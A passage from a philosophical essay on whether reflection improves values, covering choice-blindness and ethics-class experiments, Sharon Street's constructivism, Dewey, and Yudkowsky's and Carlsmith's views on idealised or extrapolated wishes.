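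Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, tried the same thing with jam and tea on 180 supermarket shoppers. Each jar held both jams, one at each end. After a shopper tasted the two jams and said which she preferred, the experimenter secretly turned the jars over, so she got the other jam when he invited her to try her favourite again. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of all switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

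This could mean that the shoppers had hardly any preference, so their mistake mattered little. But later experiments found that the trick can create a preference. When Johansson and colleagues (2014) showed people the same pairs of faces again, those who had accepted a switched photograph were more likely to choose that face.

Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) obtained a similar result with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They gave 140 people a questionnaire and secretly changed some of their answers to the opposing view. People corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained the altered answers as if they were their own. A second experiment with 232 people confirmed these results.

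The people who explained their altered answers did well by the standards of steadiness and giving reasons, since their new opinions had lasted a week and they could defend them with arguments. But the trick can't be a way to get closer to the truth, because it pushes people away from whatever they said before. Suppose 60 out of 100 people start with the right opinion, and the trick converts a fifth of each side. Then 12 people abandon the right opinion and 8 adopt it, leaving 56. Some of those 8 may have thought of a good argument while explaining an answer they never gave, so an opinion with a strange origin can still be true. Still, changing one's mind and finding reasons for the new view is not evidence that the new view is better.

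The poster study may involve the same process. In both cases, people seem to have thought of things that were easy to say and then adopted the attitude that matched.

### Lunch after an ethics class

The embezzler knows that he is doing wrong but does it anyway. To test whether evaluation affects conduct, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer looked at what students bought for lunch. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

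In the meat group, 52% of students' larger purchases (at least $4.99) contained meat before the lesson and 45% did afterwards. In the charity group, the figure was 52% both before and after. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also handed out meal vouchers to measure what students chose, but few students used them, and the voucher results showed no detectable effect.

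The same researchers followed up with *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), a study of 730 students. All of them read and discussed the philosopher James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The proportion who thought that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not they had seen the film. The researchers obtained receipts for 113 of these students, and meat fell from 51% to 42% of their larger purchases. That share did not change among 226 students who had not had the lesson. This comparison is weaker than the one in the first study, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to the lesson, but the fall was similar in size.

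These studies are better evidence about Dewey's claim than the ones on jam and posters, because the students learned something about what their enjoyment depends on, and some of them then wanted something different. The students both read the article and discussed it, so nobody knows which part of the lesson made the difference. The receipts also don't show whether those who gave up their burgers were later glad they had, which matters for Dewey's claim. The poster study did ask people how they felt weeks afterwards, but it gave them nothing to learn beforehand.

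Whether the students' attitudes improved depends on whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. Someone who thinks it is will conclude that the lesson worked, while a cattle farmer may conclude that a clever article swayed impressionable students. More receipts won't settle that disagreement, but a different experiment could help even if people still disagreed about the ethics. Half of a class could read a sound argument against eating a certain food, and the other half an equally well-written argument that depends on a false factual claim they could look up. If both halves changed their lunches by the same amount, the students would have been responding to the writing and the occasion. If only the sound argument had an effect, they would have been responding at least partly to whether what they read was true.

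## Constructed and extrapolated values, 2004 to 2026

In papers published from 2008 onwards, the American philosopher Sharon Street argues that what is valuable for a person depends on what follows from that person's existing values. A cattle farmer and a vegetarian could learn every fact about factory farming, reason without error, and still disagree about whether to eat meat. Street thinks both might then be right.

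Street calls her theory constructivism, a name that covers several views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* distinguishes normative constructivism, on which we ought to accept the moral principles that people would agree to after idealised deliberation, from metaethical constructivism, which is an account of what normative truths are. Street's theory is metaethical, and she applies it to all reasons for action.

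### What follows from a standpoint

Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains constructivism through Street's example of two simple organisms. One values only its own survival and the other only its own death. Neither is mistaken, because there is no standard outside them for what they should value. If the first organism comes upon a poisonous plant, its value and the fact that the plant is poisonous together give it a reason to leave the plant alone, even if it never learns about the poison. The second organism would have a reason to eat the plant.

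Street calls everything a person values, taken together, her standpoint. A judgement is correct for someone if it withstands scrutiny from the rest of her standpoint, given the facts. So she can go wrong by misjudging the facts, or by valuing something that conflicts with the rest of what she values. The listener who stopped liking her pop song, for example, may also value music that gets a whole wedding dancing. If she has no good reason to make an exception of this song, she is wrong by her own standards to despise it.

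The theory needs rules about what follows from what. Street denies that there are independent truths about how people ought to reason, so she says that these rules are part of what valuing is. Greif's example is a man who says he absolutely must be home by midnight, knows that only the last train will get him there, and sees no reason to catch it. On Street's view, he hasn't judged that he must get home, much as somebody without children isn't a parent, so he hasn't broken a rule of good reasoning.

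This differs from saying that a thing is good for someone if a fully informed adviser would want it for her. Dostie Proulx (2016), in *Early Forms of Metaethical Constructivism in John Dewey's Pragmatism*, reports Street's comparison with baseball. Street prefers to say that a runner who reaches the base ahead of the ball is safe because of the rules and what happened on the field, rather than because a perfectly informed umpire would call him safe. In the same way, the poison in the plant matters because the organism values survival, and nobody has to imagine an adviser's reaction to it. This gives Street a fair answer to Enoch's question about why information should matter if attitudes create value.

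Street says outright that things are valuable ultimately because we value them. Perry's argument about the first judgement seems to threaten this version of the constitution claim, but Street can accept that the first judgement had nothing to be right about. The organism's love of survival is neither correct nor incorrect, and it sets the standard for later judgements. Greif leaves open whether anyone can make a mistake relative to a value that isn't itself correct, but people make similar mistakes with conventions. A driver in Leeds who keeps to the right is making a mistake, even though driving on the left is no more correct in itself.

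### The ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula knows exactly what torture is like for his victims, chooses efficient means, and never contradicts himself. On Street's theory, he has every reason to torture people and is making no mistake.

Street accepts this but thinks the conclusion seems worse than it is because we picture an ordinary man. A creature with only that aim would be more like a visitor from another planet. Real sadists usually want other things too. A man who enjoys frightening his wife may also want her love and his children's respect, and his cruelty may not withstand scrutiny in light of his other values. The rest of us also have excellent reasons of our own to lock Caligula up.

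We would have excellent reasons to lock up Caligula, but we would also have excellent reasons to lock up a bear, so these reasons don't show that he is wrong about torture. Most people think he is wrong, and Street can agree only in the sense that torture is bad from their own standpoint. Greif seems right to conclude that Street's theory, which she presented as new, is a form of individual relativism.

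Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hope to show that Caligula is incoherent after all. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value his own humanity, as the source of his reasons, and that consistency then requires him to value other people's. The last step is doubtful, because Caligula could care about his own power to choose without caring about anyone else's.

Street also uses the case against realists, who hold that there are truths about value independent of what anyone values. She asks why we should be the ones who perceive these truths, when Caligula, or a creature that cares only about counting blades of grass, could be just as sure of his own view. She says that assuming we are right is like assuming we have won the lottery. Realists can reply that every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, whereas nobody who understands what torture does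 to people should think Caligula's outlook is as likely to be right as their own. This reply won't persuade Caligula, but a belief can be true even if some people could never be persuaded of it.

Whoever is right, the case shows how little we can expect reflection to refine values on Street's terms. Caligula is informed, consistent and content with his aim, so if he is wrong, he won't discover it by reflecting further.

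### Dewey as an early constructivist

Dostie Proulx argues that Dewey arrived at the main ideas of Street's theory decades before she did. Like Street, Dewey begins with the act of evaluating and puts off the question of what value is. He describes appraising as "assigning value to" a thing, and in 1918 he wrote of an experimental effort "to bring new goods into existence". He also thinks that people can judge only with the valuations they already have, many of which come from their community. For example, a driver may dislike the feel of a seat belt, weigh this against safety, and draw on her verdict in later judgements.

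This last similarity is real, but the quotations are weaker evidence that Dewey thought judging makes things valuable. Bringing a new good into existence may just mean making something good, as a baker does. In a passage from 1944 that Dostie Proulx quotes, Dewey says that an indifferent thing gains value when somebody actively cares for it, as a hard thing becomes soft in the heat. But people can care for a thing without evaluating it, so the passage seems closer to Perry's view than to Street's. Dostie Proulx also thinks Dewey would have refused to reduce value to natural facts, while conceding that Dewey never openly argued against doing so. White, by contrast, complained that Dewey had defined the desirable by facts about desire.

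Dewey and Street differ most over how to test an evaluation. For Street, the organism's value and the poison in the plant already settle what the organism has reason to do before it takes a bite. Dewey judges an evaluation by what happens when someone acts on it. Suppose a man who values success above everything accepts a promotion. It brings the money, status and long hours he expected, and he is miserable. Dewey would count the misery against the man's evaluation, and perhaps against his idea of success. On Street's theory, he was mistaken to accept only if his standpoint at the time gave enough weight to misery. If it didn't, he chose correctly then, although he may have good reason to resign now.

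### Choosing to value something new

Greif objects that a theory of this kind gives people no way to evaluate their distant past and future selves. This is awkward because some of the most important choices people make change what they value.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses the choice to have a first child. A woman can't know beforehand what it will be like to be this child's mother, and the experience may change what she cares about. Suppose she now rates life with a child at 3 out of 10 and life without one at 7, but would rate them at 9 and 4 if she had a child. If she doesn't have one, her ratings will stay the same. She should remain childless if she goes by her present ratings, but have the child if she goes by the ratings she would have as a mother. She will think she chose well whichever she does. She may learn from surveys of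 contented parents what she would come to think, but not which set of ratings to use. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, instead of trying to work out which life she would enjoy more.

This is a sensible way to make the decision, but it doesn't tell her whether her new preferences would be an improvement. Agnes Callard says more about that in *Aspiration* (2018), which covers slower changes that people work at. In one example, a student takes a music class because she wants to learn to value classical music. She hears little in it so far and may have to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would be disappointed if all she got from the class was chocolate and a good grade. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which anticipates a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. The listener she is trying to become sets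 the standard for her efforts now, so she can be learning before she can judge her own progress.

A cult recruit might also fit this description. He thinks his present understanding is poor, perseveres through hours of tedious chanting, and ends up as grateful as a music lover. It may also be unclear which later self should set the standard, since the listener may despise her pop song at twenty and love it again at forty.

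*Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin 2023) gives a realist account of such changes. When Kirwin came to like Rothko's paintings, they seemed always to have had a strange depth, which the description "big red square" had helped to hide. Someone can come to love classical music in much the same way. A friend who knows that she feels how precious it is to be alive might play her Beethoven's "Heiliger Dankgesang", a song of thanksgiving, and point out the most moving moments. On this view, the music was always valuable, and she has gained the expertise to hear its value. People with different expertise notice different values without anyone having to be wrong, just as a botanist and a detective notice different things in the same room.

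Kirwin doesn't claim to prove realism, and the cult recruit would also say that he had finally seen what was there. The friend can at least check part of what the newcomer has learned. If the newcomer notices that Beethoven's slow hymn comes back in a more elaborate form, the friend can confirm it in the score. So the newcomer's hearing has improved, but Street could explain the rest of what she has learned without realism, since the friend began from something the newcomer already valued.

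### Coherent extrapolated volition

Deciding which later self to trust matters much more if someone will act on the answer for everybody. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, asked what the makers of an AI should tell it to do if it might become powerful enough to remake the world. If they wrote in their own moral code, they would write in its errors too. Athenians who did this might have made slavery permanent. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead work out what people would want under better conditions, which he called our coherent extrapolated volition, and act on that.

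Yudkowsky's simplest illustration is a man who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that, in a sense, the man wants box B. The full proposal does much more than correct such mistakes. The AI would predict what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed, and stopping it would take less agreement than making it act. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting arrangement that people's extrapolated wishes could replace.

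The proposal assumes the refinement claim, because predicting what people would want after more thought is useful only if more thought makes their wishes more reliable. The jam and poster experiments don't settle whether it does, since their participants learned almost nothing new and thought for only a few minutes.

Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on people's wishes converging. Brandt doubted that ideal observers would all condemn the Hopi children's game with birds, and such disagreements might survive any amount of reflection. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that most people would come to share and act on the right moral view, even in a society with good conditions for reflection. They are more hopeful about bargains between people who still disagree. If people's wishes diverge, Yudkowsky's AI holds back, which limits both the harm and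 the good it can do.

The constitution claim would explain why predicted wishes should have any authority over people who don't yet have them. If things are good because we would want them after reflection, those wishes can't be wrong about what is good. But Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't depend on that claim. People might trust their extrapolated wishes as a patient trusts her doctor, because those wishes are more likely than their current ones to be right. They might also think it fairer to consult everybody than to let a few programmers decide.

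### Carlsmith's objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had been inclined to think that a thing is valuable for someone because an idealised version of that person would favour it, but in 2021 he set out his doubts. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which he thinks would need a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns he can't understand. As far as this idealised self can explain, nothing there is conscious, though it says the patterns are a bit like happiness. Carlsmith imagines that he can create either this world or a world of happy puppies. If his idealised self defines what is valuable for him, choosing the puppies may be a terrible mistake. But he can't tell whether that self has found something precious or has gone badly wrong while becoming more intelligent.

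To find out, he would have to know which ways of changing a person count as improvements. Brainwashing and blows to the head also change what people want. Carlsmith's subtler example is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her, and wonders whether her idealised self has read it. If there were an independent truth about egoism, she could ask whether the novel helps people see it, but the theory she is using denies that there is one.

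She might go by what she wants now, as Yudkowsky does in part when he mentions the people we wish we were. But she may have conflicting wishes about who to be, and these could be as mistaken as any others. If she asks instead what her idealised self would choose, she has to know which idealised self to ask. The one who has read the novel will recommend it, but the one who hasn't may warn her against it. Carlsmith compares this circularity to saying that the best voting procedure is whichever one would win a vote under the best voting procedure.

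He also thinks the theory makes people too passive. A woman might believe she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then get full information. Under the theory, she should now do whatever she would do in her position, but she is already in that position and hasn't decided. Carlsmith allows that theories based on desire may avoid this loop, because a desire can arise without anyone choosing it. But he thinks that at some point people have to make up their minds rather than try to match the choice another version of them would make. A friend of his was distressed to think that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, because what the friend would want under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

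### The same experiences in a different order

Carlsmith also objects that idealising a person may have no single result. Street faced a small version of this problem. Greif describes a man who values both his long-term health and the pleasure of smoking. If he reasons from either value, he should give up the other. Street says he should start with the value he holds more strongly, because it is more his own. Greif replies that Street can't justify this rule, because her rules have to be part of what valuing is, and a man who starts from the weaker value is still valuing, though badly. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that when a person's judgements conflict, Street has to deny that the person has any reason to choose any of the options, which is hard to believe.

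Reflection can also change how strongly someone holds a value. In an invented example, Marta cares equally about her family and about strangers in need, at 5 points each. She plans to spend six months nursing her mother and six months working in a refugee clinic before deciding how to live. Whichever she does first adds 3 points to the value it concerns, while the other adds only 1, because by then the first experience affects how she sees everything.

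| Order | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mother, then clinic | Family 8, strangers 5 | Family 8, strangers 6 |
| Clinic, then mother | Family 5, strangers 8 | Family 6, strangers 8 |

If she nurses her mother first, the refugees strike her as people who have been torn from what matters most, and she goes home to her family. If she works in the clinic first, nursing her mother makes her think of all the old women who have nobody to look after them, and she goes back to the clinic. She has the same two experiences either way and makes no factual mistake. In each case she is glad of the order she followed because she is glad of where it led. Street's rule about stronger values doesn't settle the matter, since her two values were equal at the start. An AI that averaged the two results would give each value 7 points, leaving her as undecided as when she started.

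Someone who wants to keep the ideal of a final, reflective self can hope that enough reflection would remove such differences. If Marta kept moving between her mother and the clinic for another ten years, she might reach the same views by either route, but nobody has a way to find out whether she would.

It may be better to tolerate some indeterminacy, as we do when we call a man bald without deciding exactly how many hairs he has to lose. Both Martas want to relieve suffering, and neither wants to torture cats. Carlsmith accepts that if nearly every plausible version of a person would condemn something, that person has good reason to avoid it. Yudkowsky's AI would rely on agreement in a similar way. This seems right, though someone still has to judge which versions are plausible, and would presumably exclude an idealised Marta who had become as cruel as Caligula.

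### A final self or a continuing trial

Marta could also improve on her present self a little at a time. She can ask what she would want after a good night's sleep and a long talk with a nurse from the clinic, without having to ask what she would want if she were vastly more intelligent. That slightly wiser Marta can then choose what to think about next.

This comes close to Dewey's method, except that he wanted people to take such steps and see what happened. His method doesn't require a final self, and it allows for surprises. If Marta goes back to the clinic and finds after a year that she has become short with the patients, she has learned something she might never have predicted.

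But a real trial doesn't avoid the problem of order. Marta can live through her year only once, whereas in imagination she could compare both orders. Small steps can also add up. If her care for her family falls by a tenth of a point each year, and she approves of every change, it will drop from 8 to 3 in fifty years. That result might have horrified her at the start, but like the man who grows callous, she won't be horrified when she gets there. Her best protection is probably other people. A sister who stayed at home can tell her what she has stopped noticing, and Marta has to answer her. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would consider the sister's objection only to the extent it predicted the sister would still hold it after reflection.

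Dewey's method is least helpful for irreversible decisions, and handing the world over to an AI could be one. In *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Carlsmith recommends what he calls "wisdom longtermism". He wants people to keep their options open and leave their descendants better able to answer questions that we can't answer now. This still requires some idea of what would make those descendants wiser than us, but they could correct that idea too, provided we hadn't already built it into something they couldn't change.
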